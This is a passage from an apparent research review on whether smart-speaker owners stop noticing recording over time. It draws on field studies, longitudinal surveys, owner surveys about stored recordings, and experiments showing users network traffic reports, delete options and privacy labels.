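The studies agree fairly well on the typical course of use. People explore a new device, find that it does less than they hoped, and then either settle into a few regular uses or give it up. The timing varies widely. De Graaf and colleagues cite a study in which smartphone users reached steady use after four weeks. With the rabbit, novelty wore off after about two months, but most participants had still not established steady use by then. Losing novelty is also a separate process from becoming a habit. De Graaf and colleagues cite research on everyday habits in which a new behaviour took 66 days on average to become habitual, ranging from 18 days for drinking a glass of water to 254 for doing 50 push-ups.

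None of these studies counted how often people noticed that a device was recording, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference from this pattern over time and from the experiments on habituation.

| Stage | What owners typically do | What probably happens to their attention to recording |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Try out functions, look things up, show the device to visitors | They have their best chance of learning what the lights mean, but are mainly interested in what the device can do |
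| Disappointment | Deal with faults, use the device less | They think about it less, unless a fault sends them into the settings |
| Routine | Repeat a few commands at the same times of day | They see the same signals every day, usually for harmless reasons, and stop noticing them |
| Abandonment | Leave the device where it is | They no longer look at it, although its microphone may still be on |

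People can stop noticing even a robot that moves. Sung and colleagues cite a trial in which people began to ignore a large robot guide in a hallway within days, and a three-month trial in which people forgot about a robot that was out on an errand. If a home robot signalled recording by the way it moved, its owners might well stop noticing the signal.

Abandoned devices deserve more attention, because researchers usually stop studying a device when people stop using it. Families may keep a robot long after that. *The robot that stayed*, a 2025 study of children and their families, attributes this to emotional attachment and to what the robot had come to symbolise. An unplugged robot does no harm, but a smart speaker left plugged in can still start recording by mistake when the family no longer talks to it and nobody in the room expects it to record.

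### Measuring liking and vigilance together

Suppose Maria and a neighbour both rate their speakers 5 out of 10 in the first month and 8 in the sixth. In the first month, each notices the ring 8 times out of 10. By the sixth month, Maria notices it only 2 times out of 10, while the neighbour still notices it 8 times but has come to love the speaker's music. A researcher who had only the ratings couldn't tell which of them now noticed the ring less often. Maria's vigilance would have fallen just as far if she had come to hate the speaker.

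Most of the field studies collected only data equivalent to the ratings, or records of use. For their Danish master's thesis, *To Simplify or Not to Simplify*, Nuur, Calundan and Jensen (2019) logged every command that four households gave to a speaker over four weeks. In the exploratory phase, the two households with a full range of functions gave an average of 37.5 commands a day, compared with 9.15 for the two with a simplified speaker. The log shows who used the speaker more, but not who looked at it when it started recording by mistake, because looking at the speaker leaves no command in the log.

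Data about privacy features can mislead in the same way, because a feature may be used less without users becoming careless. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025) describes a 25-day trial in which ten people used a home assistant that ran mostly on local hardware. Their ratings for ease of use and personalisation rose steadily, while a privacy component called PrivShield became active less and less often, until it hardly ever was. PrivShield was needed less because the assistant had learned their preferences and relied less on a language model in the cloud.

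A useful study would start before the device arrives and record at least three things at every visit: how much people like it, what they expect the company to do with their data, and how often they react when it records. Researchers would need to observe those reactions, because people are bad at reporting their own inattention. Diaries won't work either. When Sung and colleagues asked their first four households to log each use of the robot, only one person did. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) shows, for a different question, that methods can be combined on a large scale. Researchers gave a small robot called Cozmo to 321 children aged eight and nine, returned to them in six waves, and collected both observations and the children's own reports.

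Such a study would also have to keep in touch with people who stop using the device and ask them why. The final average leaves out both those who got bored with it and those who could no longer tolerate its microphone, but only the second group can explain how the device affected their trust.

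## What users report in surveys and interviews

Visiting homes for months is expensive, so field studies rarely include more than a few dozen households. Surveys can reach thousands of people, but most collect answers from each person only once, so they can't show whether anyone has changed. Two surveys covered the same people more than once, one on sharing personal information online and the other on voice assistants.

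### Following the same people

Suppose a survey finds that Maria worries less about privacy than her neighbour and also shares more. Worrying less may not be why she shares more, because the two women also differ in age, income and temperament, and any of these could explain both answers. Seeing what Maria does when she is more worried than usual would be more informative.

Dienlin, Masur and Trepte, in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, separated these two comparisons with a statistical model. In simplified form, it splits each answer into three parts:

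answer = average of everyone in that survey + this person's usual distance from the average + this person's departure from their own usual level

Say the average concern is 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, and Maria usually scores 0.6 below average. Her expected answer is 3.0. If she answers 3.5 this time, she is 0.5 more concerned than usual, whatever her neighbour says. To look for later effects, the model uses only such departures:

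s₂ = a·s₁ + b·c₁ + e

Here c₁ and s₁ are how far a person's concern and sharing in one survey are from their usual levels, s₂ is the same measure for sharing six months later, and e is the unexplained remainder. If b is negative, people who are more concerned than usual in May share less than usual in November, after allowing for how much they shared in May. The full model also includes attitudes towards sharing.

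The researchers sent paper questionnaires to a sample of the German population three times between May 2014 and May 2015 and analysed the answers of 1,403 people. Respondents rated their concern that companies, intelligence services or strangers might collect information about them, and reported how often they disclosed ten kinds of information online, such as their address or medical details. In the table, 0 means no relationship, and a minus sign means more of one goes with less of the other.

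| Relationship | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| People more concerned than others, and how much they share | −0.09 |
| People more concerned than usual, and how much they share at that time | −0.10 |
| Concern now, and sharing six months later | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Sharing now, and concern six months later | −0.03 (not significant) |

People therefore shared slightly less when they were more concerned than usual, but the link is weak. The coefficient was −0.10, so these changes in concern were associated with about 1% of the variation in sharing. The study found no effect in either direction six months later, and it was large enough that it would probably have detected a later effect of 0.10.

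The last row is most relevant to the effects of repeated use. Dienlin and colleagues had considered that people who share more might either get used to it and worry less, as the mere-exposure effect suggests, or realise how much they have given away and worry more. If each happens to some people, the effects could cancel out and leave an average close to zero.

The model could also miss habituation that affects everyone equally. If every German's concern fell by the same amount, the survey averages would fall, but no one's distance from the average would change. Average concern did fall slightly over the year, from 3.67 to 3.59, while sharing hardly changed. This drop may have other causes. For example, by 2015 people may have been thinking less about the mass surveillance by intelligence services that Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013.

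Roques and colleagues concluded from their study of students in a monitored flat in Montpellier that the link between worry and behaviour weakens over months of monitoring. In the German data, the link between concern and sharing stayed about the same from one survey to the next. But most of the German participants had probably used the internet for years, so the survey missed their first months online, and the students in Montpellier changed most in their first months of monitoring.

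Six months may also be too long between surveys. Dienlin and colleagues cite an analysis of online searches which found that interest in privacy rose after Snowden's revelations and returned to its earlier level within two weeks. If concern fades as quickly after a scare about smart speakers, a survey every six months would usually miss it.

The study also relied on self-reported sharing and did not cover devices. People decide each time whether to type their address into a website, but a speaker can record a conversation without any such decision, so concern has fewer chances to affect what it captures.

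Xu and Li (2024), in *A tool or a social being?*, questioned 354 users of voice assistants twice over two months. They distinguished functional use, which treats the assistant as a tool, from relational use, which treats it as a social being. Relational use led people to tell the assistant more about themselves, which in turn led to more relational use. People who disclosed more were later more concerned about privacy, but greater concern did not lead people to disclose less.

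Concern rose with use, which suggests that use doesn't simply reassure people. Someone who tells Alexa about an argument with a partner has more to lose from a leak than someone who only sets timers. Concern didn't reduce disclosure, perhaps because these users felt resigned or because they found the conversations worth the risk.

However, estimating a person's usual level and their departures from it takes at least three surveys, and Xu and Li had only two. Their results may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between people. For example, talkative users may be people whose worries were growing anyway. Two months is also too short to show how concern changes after years with a speaker.

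### Why owners may look calmer than other people

Many surveys compare speaker owners with people who have no speaker. This comparison can't show whether owners got used to being recorded, because owners may also worry less if the worried ones stopped using their speakers. Suppose 100 people buy a speaker, 40 of them are worried about recording, and 20 of those 40 unplug theirs within a year. The worried share of users falls from 40% to 25% (20 of 80), although nobody changed their mind. A survey that followed all 100 buyers would still find 40 worried people.

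Worried people may also never buy a speaker. The trade publication Voicebot reported in *Privacy Concerns Rise Significantly as 1-in-3 Consumers Cite it as Reason* (2020) that 33% of American adults named recording as a top reason for not buying one, more than twice the share in 2018. For *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 people who had considered getting a speaker and decided against it, eight because of privacy and nine because they saw too little use for one. One of the eight, who felt strongly about privacy, said they might accept a speaker as a gift.

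The size of the gap in concern between owners and non-owners is uncertain. In 2018, 27.7% of non-owners and 21.9% of owners were very concerned about the privacy of smart speakers, according to WARC, a marketing information service. A year later, the broadcaster NPR and Edison Research asked whether people worried that hackers could use a speaker to get into their home or personal information. According to Advertising Week 360's *For Smart Audio, Engagement Is Key*, 58% of owners and 57% of non-owners said yes. These similar figures don't show that owning a speaker has no effect on concern, because less worried people may have bought speakers and then become more worried.

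Comparing surveys from different years also doesn't show whether individual owners get used to constant listening. Media Confidential's *Smart Speaker Users Still Have Privacy Concerns* (2022) reports that 38% of American owners were bothered by it in 2017 and 47% in 2022. But each survey questioned different people, and many more had bought a speaker by 2022, so the overall figure could rise even if the original owners became less bothered. For example, if the original owners made up a third of all owners in 2022, and 30% of them and about 56% of the newer owners were bothered, the overall figure would be 47%.

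Comparing new with long-standing owners doesn't solve the problem. YouGov notes that people who have had a speaker for more than two years tend to be fonder of it, but owners who disliked theirs may have got rid of it by then. It also reports that 54% of owners trust the manufacturers to keep their information safe. In RadioInsight's account of the 2019 survey, owners of more than two years used an average of 7 skills a week, compared with 12 among those in their first three months. This fits the decline in exploration that field studies have found, but the long-standing owners had bought earlier models and may have been a different kind of customer from the start.

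Surveys can include people who have stopped using their smart speaker. For *Privacy and smart speakers*, Lutz and Newlands (2021) recruited 367 people in Britain, including 16 who no longer used a smart speaker. They asked these 16 why they had stopped, but their main analysis covers only current users of Amazon and Google speakers.

### What owners know about their recordings

Malkin and colleagues' February 2019 survey of 116 smart speaker owners provides the clearest evidence of what people learn from using one. The owners installed a browser extension that fetched recordings from their own Amazon or Google account, and answered questions after hearing up to five chosen at random. Half had owned their speaker for at least 14 months, and the median account held 1,850 interactions, or about four a day.

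Many respondents still did not know that Amazon and Google were keeping the recordings permanently. The table compares the respondents' answers with those of the 17 speaker users Lau and colleagues interviewed in summer 2017.

| | Malkin and colleagues, 116 owners | Lau and colleagues, 17 users |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the company kept recordings indefinitely | 48% | no figure |
| Believed that it kept them temporarily or not at all | 46% | no figure |
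| Knew that they could review recordings | 44% | 15 people |
| Had reviewed any | just under a third | at least 11 people |
| Had deleted any | 8% | 1 person |

The difference in the third row may be due to whom Lau and colleagues recruited. Eleven of their 17 participants described themselves as early adopters, who enjoy trying new technology and exploring its app. But in both studies, hardly anybody deleted recordings, even among people who knew the recordings existed.

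Most people who reviewed recordings did so out of curiosity or to find out why the assistant had misunderstood them. In Lau and colleagues' interviews, one parent liked to hear the children's old requests, and another user checked what house-sitters had asked for. Only two of the 17 users saw the recordings page as a way to protect their privacy. The number of visits to that page would therefore be a poor measure of how carefully customers guard their privacy.

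When Malkin and colleagues played people recordings from their smart speakers, 45% wanted to delete at least one, and 14% wanted to delete all they heard. The rest would have kept everything, usually because the recordings contained nothing private. Some people who hadn't worried about recordings of their own voice objected to hearing someone else's. One parent was "kind of shocked" to hear a son on the recording. The parent probably knew that the boy talked to the speaker, but not that the company still had the recording.

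People were much keener on protection that required no work. Asked about a setting that would delete recordings automatically after a time of their choice, 78% said they would probably turn it on. Those who wanted a fixed limit chose a median of 28 days. Only 8% had deleted any recordings themselves, which suggests that many owners cared about their recordings but found it too much trouble to go through hundreds of them or didn't know that they could. However, it is easier to say in a survey that you would change a setting than to change it, and many of these people had only just learned that their recordings existed.

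Privacy fatigue would produce a similar contrast, since tired users accept help that takes no effort. To tell fatigue from ignorance, a researcher would need to study people who had known about the recordings for months and used to delete them regularly. If they had stopped but still wanted automatic deletion, fatigue would be the better explanation.

### Muting, unplugging and talking elsewhere

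Protective behaviour other than deletion was also rare. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 19% of respondents had ever done anything to protect their privacy from the speaker, most often turning off the microphone or unplugging the device. Lutz and Newlands asked how often people used 16 kinds of protective behaviour, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). The average was 1.76 for technical measures such as muting, 1.64 for managing data and 1.44 for social measures such as avoiding sensitive topics. Most of their respondents (72%) never switched the speaker off for a serious or private conversation.

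Lutz and Newlands suggest that social measures are rare because of habituation. But they surveyed owners only once, in autumn 2019, so their data can't show that these owners had ever watched their words. Some may never have thought about it, and others may have put the speaker in a room where nobody has serious conversations.

One of the survey's results partly supports a role for repeated use. People who used the speaker more often were less likely to take social measures but more likely to take technical ones. If frequent use only made people less vigilant, both should have been less common. Frequent users may have more occasion to mute the speaker, or may mute it instead of watching what they say. The survey measured how often people used the speaker rather than how long they had owned it.

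People who worried more about Amazon or Google did more to protect their privacy. Worry about contractors listening to recordings was stronger on average, but it made no difference to what people did. People worried about their government managed their data less than others, which Lutz and Newlands think could reflect fatigue, apathy or cynicism. Privacy cynicism is a distrustful attitude, close to resignation, in which people see protecting their data as pointless. People worried about the government may instead have doubted that deleting a recording from their account would keep it from the police.

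Long-standing owners can also remain careful about what their smart speakers pick up. Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, gave diaries, maps and written scenarios to 16 people in Riyadh and Jeddah who had owned a speaker for between eight months and eight years, then interviewed them. One man who had used Alexa for five years muted the device whenever it came on unexpectedly. Another, after four years of use, muted or unplugged his when he wanted to hide something. A third, after three years, still tried to keep sensitive information away from his speaker.

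It is harder to say how common such people are. The Saudi diaries and scenarios were about privacy, and one scenario described a speaker that switches on by itself during a private conversation. Participants therefore spent a week thinking about privacy, which Lau and colleagues had deliberately kept out of their recruitment material. This makes it unsurprising that the Saudi diaries contained a lot of protective behaviour and Lau and colleagues' diaries contained none. Alorini and colleagues also stress norms of modesty and family honour. One participant remembered a female guest who was uncomfortable near a device with a camera. In such a household, the social consequences of being recorded may keep people alert even if they have grown used to the device.

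The Saudi interviews also show why a count of muted microphones can mislead, since an owner who never presses the mute button may have another method they trust more. A woman who had owned her speaker for nine months said, "I didn't trust the mute button… I just unplug the speaker." Lau and colleagues had found the same doubt in the United States. Eleven of their users knew about the button, but only two used it, one of them mainly to stop a child playing with the speaker. Nine users first thought of unplugging the speaker to stop the microphone. One considered this safer "because I understand how electricity works".

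### Reasons that fit the five explanations

Some young people know about recording but lack the knowledge or confidence to change their privacy settings. *Convenience vs. Control* (Campbell, De Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 26 Canadians aged 16 to 24, some of whom didn't use voice assistants. One participant had never changed the privacy settings because "I don't know where to push or what to do in settings." Another rated their confidence in managing them at 0%. Both knew that recording happens, and neither was convinced that nothing would help. They might act if someone showed them the right menu.

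The table sorts statements from the interviews and surveys by the five explanations for why a user may seem unconcerned.

| Explanation | What people said |
|---|---|
| Never knew | "I had no idea that the recordings were stored" (Malkin and colleagues) |
| Stopped noticing | No clear example |
| Gave up | "It was just too much to fight" (Lau and colleagues); "they're going to do it, like, no matter what" (Campbell and colleagues) |
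| Changed their behaviour | "Now we turn the assistant off when we have private conversations" (Alorini and colleagues) |
| Had grounds for trust | One user looks online to see exactly what the speaker has recorded (Lau and colleagues) |

People can't report what they failed to notice, so the gap in the second row doesn't show that habituation is rare. Six of the users in Lau and colleagues' study mentioned accidental activations and mostly found them funny, but their diaries couldn't include any activations they missed.

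Users find resignation much easier to put into words, and it often began before they owned a speaker. Two users in Lau and colleagues' study had once gone to great lengths to protect their privacy, but gave up because finding alternatives to large companies' email and storage services took too much time. One then bought a Google phone and decided to let the company have everything. Both had little resistance left when they bought a speaker, so living with it did not wear them down. A researcher who first met them in their second year of ownership could easily have attributed their resignation to the speaker.

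A young Canadian described fatigue, saying, "I don't have the energy to track everything." That person might still welcome a speaker that deleted recordings automatically.

People may also protect themselves less because they need the device. A student in the Canadian focus groups accepted the permissions that school apps required because there was no other way to use the apps. Khatun and colleagues suggest that people who rely heavily on a technology may take no protective steps even after learning what it does with their data. This acceptance depends on the alternatives, though it can look like resignation. The student might switch immediately if the school offered an app that asked for fewer permissions.

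Other reasons fit none of the five explanations well. Lau and colleagues counted five users who tried not to think about privacy. One said she was "afraid to dig too much into it" because of what she might learn about how much companies knew. Such users would also say they rarely think about recording, but they are trying not to. A new tone or light would probably upset them without prompting them to find out more.

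Many people also said that they had nothing to hide, or that their requests were too dull to interest anybody. For people who have listened to a sample of their recordings, as Malkin and colleagues' participants had, this is a reasonable judgement about what those recordings contain, but it is a weaker argument about what a company can learn by combining thousands of them. Some of Lau and colleagues' users argued that recording everything would take too much storage and computing power. This may be a good reason to doubt that a company keeps every sound from every home, but it doesn't rule out recording particular people.

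The user who checked the recordings online had better evidence, because the list showed what the speaker had captured after the wake word. But the list comes from the company, and one non-user in the same study doubted that it was complete. Another user trusted Google because they couldn't "find any instances of them breaking my trust", which is the same kind of weak evidence as Maria's months without incident.

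Some people gave more than one reason. A Saudi man who had used speakers for eight years first said "I don't mind", then said he feared that passwords could leak. He had also found the privacy settings very difficult because they offered too many choices. A questionnaire that recorded only his first answer would have classed him as unconcerned.

### How much habituation is left to explain

Malkin and colleagues' survey allows a rough estimate of how much ignorance contributes to owners' inaction. About 52% of owners were wrong or unsure about how long the company kept their recordings. At the end of the survey, 24% of all respondents said they intended to take steps to protect their privacy because of something they had learned from it. Even if all of them had been wrong or unsure about retention, they would make up less than half of that group. Ignorance could account for the inaction of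 about a quarter of owners, and probably fewer, because people don't always carry out such plans.

More information would not have been enough for the others. Some had seen nothing worrying in their recordings, while others may have lacked the confidence to use the settings. Campbell (2026), in *Privacy by Voice*, surveyed 469 Canadians aged 16 to 24 and concluded that young people need confidence in managing their privacy before they will protect it. The survey measured everything at one time, so the confidence could partly result from protecting their privacy, such as by finding the mute button and seeing it work.

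Resignation seems at least as common as ignorance in Lau and colleagues' small group. At least seven of their 17 users expressed some resignation about the loss of privacy, one had never connected speakers with privacy, and five avoided thinking about it. The researchers quote one person in two of these categories, so 12 or 13 people had a reason other than habituation for not acting. The proportion may be quite different among owners who aren't early adopters and don't live in an American university town.

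Ignorance and resignation can therefore explain much of the inaction that researchers sometimes attribute to habituation, especially the failure to delete recordings or change settings. Owners who notice the light every time may still do neither if they don't know about the option or don't believe it works. Subtracting the ignorant and the resigned from 100% doesn't give the share of owners who are habituated, because some of the rest are content with good reason. Some resigned owners may also have stopped seeing the light, in which case a survey would record only their resignation.

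Surveys probably make households seem better informed than they are, because researchers mostly question the person who controls the device. Malkin and colleagues deliberately excluded everyone else. Two of Lau and colleagues' 17 users had a speaker set up by their spouse, and neither knew it had a mute button. People like Ruth may know even less. One of the Saudi participants, a 19-year-old man, kept his speaker in his bedroom and said his family didn't know about it. He switched it off when someone came in, but if he forgot, the visitor would have no reason to look for an indicator light.

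## What happens when users are shown where their data goes

Owners who have never known what their devices send can't decide whether to object. Researchers have tried to inform them with traffic reports, short explanations, delete buttons and labels on the box, and have mostly measured whether people then felt better or worse about the device. But an accurate report ought to make people feel worse about a device that misuses their data. It could also make someone like Tom, who stopped noticing the speaker long ago, pay attention to it again, even if his trust in Amazon doesn't change.

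### Thirty-five people and their own devices

In August 2026, Khatun and colleagues published the most direct test so far, a field study and an online experiment. In the field study, people installed IoT Inspector at home and answered a few questions before they saw its report on which companies their devices contacted. After they had browsed the report for at least five minutes, more questions appeared in a pop-up window. They could also tick any connections they would want to block in future.

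The researchers then tested expectation-confirmation theory's prediction that trust leads to confirmed expectations, then to satisfaction, then to continued use. The table shows roughly how many standard deviations higher the second answer in each pair was when the first was one standard deviation higher.

| Link | Field study, 35 people | Experiment, 132 people |
|---|---|---|
| Prior trust and confirmed expectations | 0.885 | 0.469 |
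| Confirmed expectations and satisfaction | 0.409 | 0.443 |
| Satisfaction and intention to keep using the device | 0.395 | 0.546 |
| Satisfaction and willingness to block traffic | −1.263 | 0.140 (not significant) |
| Concern about data collection and willingness to block traffic | not tested | 0.409 |

The first three links were positive in both studies, as the theory predicts. Their product in the field study was 0.14, so through this chain, much higher prior trust was associated with only a slightly stronger intention to keep the devices. "Satisfaction" here means agreement that the benefits of the devices can offset the risks of disclosing information, so someone who loved the music but feared the risks could score low.

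The two studies had different results on blocking. In the field study, less satisfied people wanted to block more traffic. In the experiment, satisfaction made no significant difference, and the best predictor was how much people minded corporate data collection before they saw any report. Khatun and colleagues suggest that people in the field study may have weighed the consequences more carefully because the report was about real devices in their homes. The samples and questions also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

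Neither study shows whether transparency raises trust, because neither asked the same trust question before and after the report. The field study also measured satisfaction only afterwards, so it can't support the researchers' remark that the report damaged satisfaction. It had no control group, and people who saw no report might have shown similar links between their answers, because people who like their devices tend to answer every question about them favourably.

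The participants were also unusual, because they had joined a waiting list for a tool that monitors home networks. Only 35 of the 152 who completed the first survey also completed the second. Those 35 didn't differ significantly from the rest in their first answers, but the first survey came before the report, so it can't show whether some people closed the program because the report upset or bored them.

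The researchers measured each idea with a single question to keep the unpaid survey short. This matters most for the question about confirmed expectations, because people could agree with it for opposite reasons.

### Confirmed trust or confirmed distrust

Before the report, 15 of the 35 people disagreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind when handling personal data, nine were neutral and 11 agreed. Afterwards, 28 agreed that most of their expectations about how the devices handled their data "were confirmed". Only seven did not, so the 28 must have included at least eight of the 15 people who had disagreed before the report.

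They may well have meant that the report confirmed their distrust. If Tom expects the television to send data to advertisers and then sees that it contacts several of them, he can truthfully say that the report confirmed his expectations. A high score on this question would then mean that his low trust was accurate, or at least that he saw nothing to change his mind.

A strong positive correlation between prior trust and confirmation doesn't rule this out, because people with more trust can agree more strongly than people with less even when both groups agree. If the 35 people ranked in exactly the same order on both questions, eight of the distrustful people would still agree that their expectations were confirmed, five of them only "somewhat", while everyone who trusted their devices would agree or strongly agree. On a scale of 1 to 7, the correlation between the two answers would be about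 0.80.

No other arrangement of the published answers gives a higher correlation, so the reported 0.885 is too high to come from a model that treats the answers as ordinary numbers. It presumably comes from a model that treats them as ranked categories, which can give higher values. Either way, the figure is weak evidence of how strong the link is among smart-home owners in general.

The seven people who did not agree are just as hard to interpret. For the link to be so strong, most of them must have started with low trust. A distrustful person whose expectations were not confirmed should be pleasantly surprised and therefore more satisfied, but people with lower confirmation scores were less satisfied. This suggests that at least some participants took the question to be about whether their devices deserved trust, while others answered it literally.

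The experiment provides further evidence that the question was ambiguous. Khatun and colleagues asked it again, along with four others, such as whether the device had put the user's interests first. The four new questions each shared between 76% and 91% of their variation with the common factor behind the answers, but the original shared only 29%, so the researchers dropped it. The remaining four measured whether the report made a favourable impression. Someone whose distrust was confirmed would score high on the field study's question and low on the experiment's, even though the researchers call both results "trust confirmation".

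### Ten times the advertising traffic

For the experiment, Khatun and colleagues recruited 132 American adults who owned a smart speaker, television or camera. Each named the device they used most and its brand, then watched a progress bar that said "Analyzing your network data". The report that followed was simulated and came in two versions. Both showed the same traffic with the manufacturer, but one showed about 200 kilobytes exchanged with advertising companies (about 14% of all traffic) and the other about 2,100 (about 63%). The researchers revealed the deception afterwards, and nobody withdrew their data.

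On average, satisfaction, concern about data collection and intention to keep using the device did not differ significantly between the two reports. Satisfaction was, if anything, slightly higher after the report with more advertising. The heavier traffic changed how strongly people's earlier intentions predicted their later ones, but this finding came from an additional analysis of several outcomes, where one such result could easily arise by chance.

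Participants in the main experiment might not have noticed the difference, because each saw only one report and may not have known whether 1.2 megabytes sent to advertisers was a lot. In a separate check, 30 people who had seen both reports rated advertising traffic as clearly higher in the one that showed more.

About 60% of each group said, in their own words, that the practices in the report matched their expectations, but their reasons were very different, as the table shows. Some people gave more than one reason, and some answers were too short to classify.

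| Why the report matched expectations | More advertising, 39 people | Less advertising, 38 people |
|---|---|---|
| They already knew about such practices | 23 | 18 |
| The sharing was less than they had feared | 4 | 16 |
| They saw it as normal or unavoidable | 11 | 4 |
| It matched overall but included a surprise | 5 | 1 |

One person in the third row said that people are "almost never given a choice" about the terms. This is resignation, but a yes-or-no question would have grouped that person with people who understood and accepted the practices. The figure in the first row may also be too high, because nobody had to write down beforehand what they thought the device sent, and it is easy to say afterwards that one knew all along.

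Twelve of the 65 people who saw the report with heavier traffic said it didn't match their expectations or expressed distrust, compared with seven of the 65 who saw the other report. One Echo owner couldn't understand why the speaker would send "so much (or really any) data" in ten minutes. The owner was paying attention to data capture again at that moment, but the report was invented, so a convincing report can restore attention while leaving people with a false belief about their own device.

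### Explanations and delete buttons

Most people will never install a network monitor, so it is simpler to tell them what a device does. Seymour and Such (2022) analysed answers from 1,290 voice-assistant owners in Britain in *Ignorance is Bliss?*. Each owner read about a fictional assistant that worked offline, used its maker's online services, or also used other companies' services. Every version explained how the assistant worked, and some added facts about reliability, security or privacy. The privacy facts were not very reassuring, since they included the storage of recordings on the provider's servers.

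Even so, people who read only the added privacy facts rated a data breach 0.66 points less likely, on a seven-point scale, than people who read only the added reliability facts. Seymour and Such conclude that privacy explanations relieve privacy concerns and that explanations of unreliability make people trust the device's competence less. The second conclusion makes sense, because those explanations told people that the assistant might mishear them and order the wrong thing. The first is less certain, because people who read the privacy facts were not significantly less worried than people who read only how the assistant worked. The privacy facts may just have been less alarming than the ones about accidental recordings and fraud.

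Trust in the company behind the assistant hardly depended on the explanation. It depended more on which brand of assistant people already owned. The fictional assistant had no named maker, so participants probably judged it by the company they knew. Someone who has owned an Echo for two years may likewise interpret a new notice based on what they already think of Amazon.

Owners also repeated familiar facts more readily than new ones. When participants explained the assistant in their own words, most mentioned the wake word. A sixth of participants had read about "skill squatting", in which someone gives a malicious add-on the same name as a genuine one, but none of the explanations the researchers examined mentioned it. Those participants may have lacked room for it in a short summary, but it is also a risk that owners could not learn about from everyday use.

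A delete button shows people that their data is stored and lets them remove it. In *Will Deleting History Make Alexa More Trustworthy?* (Cho, Sundar and colleagues, 2020), 90 people asked an Echo several health questions. According to Penn State's *Do privacy controls lead to more trust in Alexa?*, the researchers gave a random half of them privacy options, such as deleting their voice recordings. They also let a random half change the content, for example its length or source.

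Privacy options raised trust among regular users but lowered it among "power users", who had more technical skill. People with strong privacy concerns trusted Alexa less when they received only privacy options. Trust was highest when people could adjust both privacy and content. Sundar's explanation is that privacy settings remind people of privacy problems they already know about.

Some of this concerned trust in what Alexa said. Penn State reports that privacy-sensitive people found the content less credible when they had only the privacy options. That is a strange reaction if they were judging how Amazon handles recordings, because deleting a recording doesn't affect whether a health answer is right. Apparently, either doubt about one part of the product spread to another, or having some control over the content made the whole session more pleasant.

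The drop in trust among power users may have been a correction, even if it looks like a failure to a company that wants more trust. If these users had stopped thinking about stored recordings, the button reminded them, and their lower trust could have been more accurate. But if they were already taking the recordings into account, they learned nothing bad about Alexa from the button and should not have trusted it less. To tell which was the case, the researchers would have needed to ask participants what they believed about the recordings before showing them the button.

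A button also doesn't prove that the company has deleted anything. Campbell and colleagues found that young Canadians worried about whether and where companies save their voices, and that hardly anyone read the policies where they might have found out. They recommend a receipt after each deletion and a simple record of past activity, so that users can check that their privacy settings work. A receipt would be better evidence than a button, though it would still come from the company.

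### Six weeks with a traffic display

Most of these disclosures lasted minutes, but Seymour, Kraemer and colleagues (2020) left one in place for six weeks in *Informing the Design of Privacy-Empowering Tools for the Connected Home*. They installed a device called Aretha in three households. It sat between the home's devices and the internet, and an always-on screen showed which companies received data. For the first two weeks, Aretha only displayed traffic. It then added short lessons on how the internet and the data economy work, and for the last two weeks it let people block connections.

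The three monitoring devices recorded traffic from 19 devices to 428 destinations in 41 jurisdictions. On average, a household's three largest destinations received 74% of its data. The display made people more aware of who received their data, but they paid more attention to unfamiliar names than to the large companies that received most of it.

The first participant began the study convinced it was too late to control his data. He never believed he could get it back, but he started looking up unfamiliar companies in the national register and used what he learned to decide where to shop. His partner, who hadn't managed the household's technology before, also began to watch the display. She would open a web page and immediately check whether the traffic changed. A similar screen in Maria's kitchen could inform Ruth, who would never see a report in the account holder's app.

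The second participant lived with a partner and five children in a heavily automated home. His son watched the screen and asked why they were sending so much data to a weather service. When the participant blocked one company, comments disappeared from YouTube videos, and he became reluctant to block anything else. All three households made very few blocking rules. They had hundreds of destinations to judge and could not tell which were safe to block.

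The ticked boxes in the study by Khatun and colleagues show which connections people wished to block, but they may overstate how many people would keep blocked, because blocking real traffic can stop something the family uses. Tom might tick ten connections in a report but keep only two blocked after the first evening without YouTube comments.

The third participant provides the best evidence that transparency can restore vigilance. During the study she began to notice website cookie banners and permission requests on her phone, which she had been ignoring without realising it. Her family also stopped their daughter from sharing accounts, and the participant felt more in control of the family's data. Her renewed attention resembles dishabituation, since a new stimulus in the hallway seems to have revived her response to old ones. But the lessons had also taught her why those requests matter,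 so she may have been acting on new knowledge.

The same woman became less engaged with Aretha over the weeks. She kept seeing new company names but was less inclined to investigate them, and she left some of the lessons to her partner, who worked in IT. She may have habituated to the display, found that looking up companies didn't ease her concerns, or seen the task as her partner's job. Nobody counted how often she looked at the screen each week, so the study doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

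Aretha would have been difficult to use as a test of habituation because it changed every two weeks. If people had looked at it more in the third week, the new lessons could have been the reason. The participants had also volunteered for a study on privacy, received £200 in vouchers and agreed to use the system about every other day, or roughly 21 times in total. They might have used it much less if nobody had asked them to. The display covered phones and laptops too, so only part of what they learned was about always-on devices.

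### Labels on the box

Researchers have proposed privacy and security labels, modelled on food nutrition labels, that buyers could see before they get used to a device. The labels would state, for example, what sensors a device has and whether its maker shares the data. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues surveyed 1,371 people to test how each item on such a label affected their sense of risk and their willingness to buy. According to a summary by Khatun and colleagues, people were more willing to buy a device if they knew the company would not keep their data or share it with others.

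Survey answers may not predict what people buy. Khatun and colleagues contrast this survey with interviews in which most buyers of smart devices said privacy and security had not been a major consideration when they bought them. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, in *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, therefore ran an incentive-compatible study, meaning that its 180 participants had a real reason to state the price they would actually pay.

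When labels are voluntary, companies decide whether to inform buyers. According to Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), Emami-Naeini warned that companies could opt out if they feared that transparency would drive customers away. The researchers recommend mandatory labels. If only companies with good practices use labels, a missing label should make buyers suspicious, but only once labels are common enough for people to notice when one is missing. *LLM-Powered Analysis of IoT User Reviews* (2026) notes that they are not yet widely adopted.

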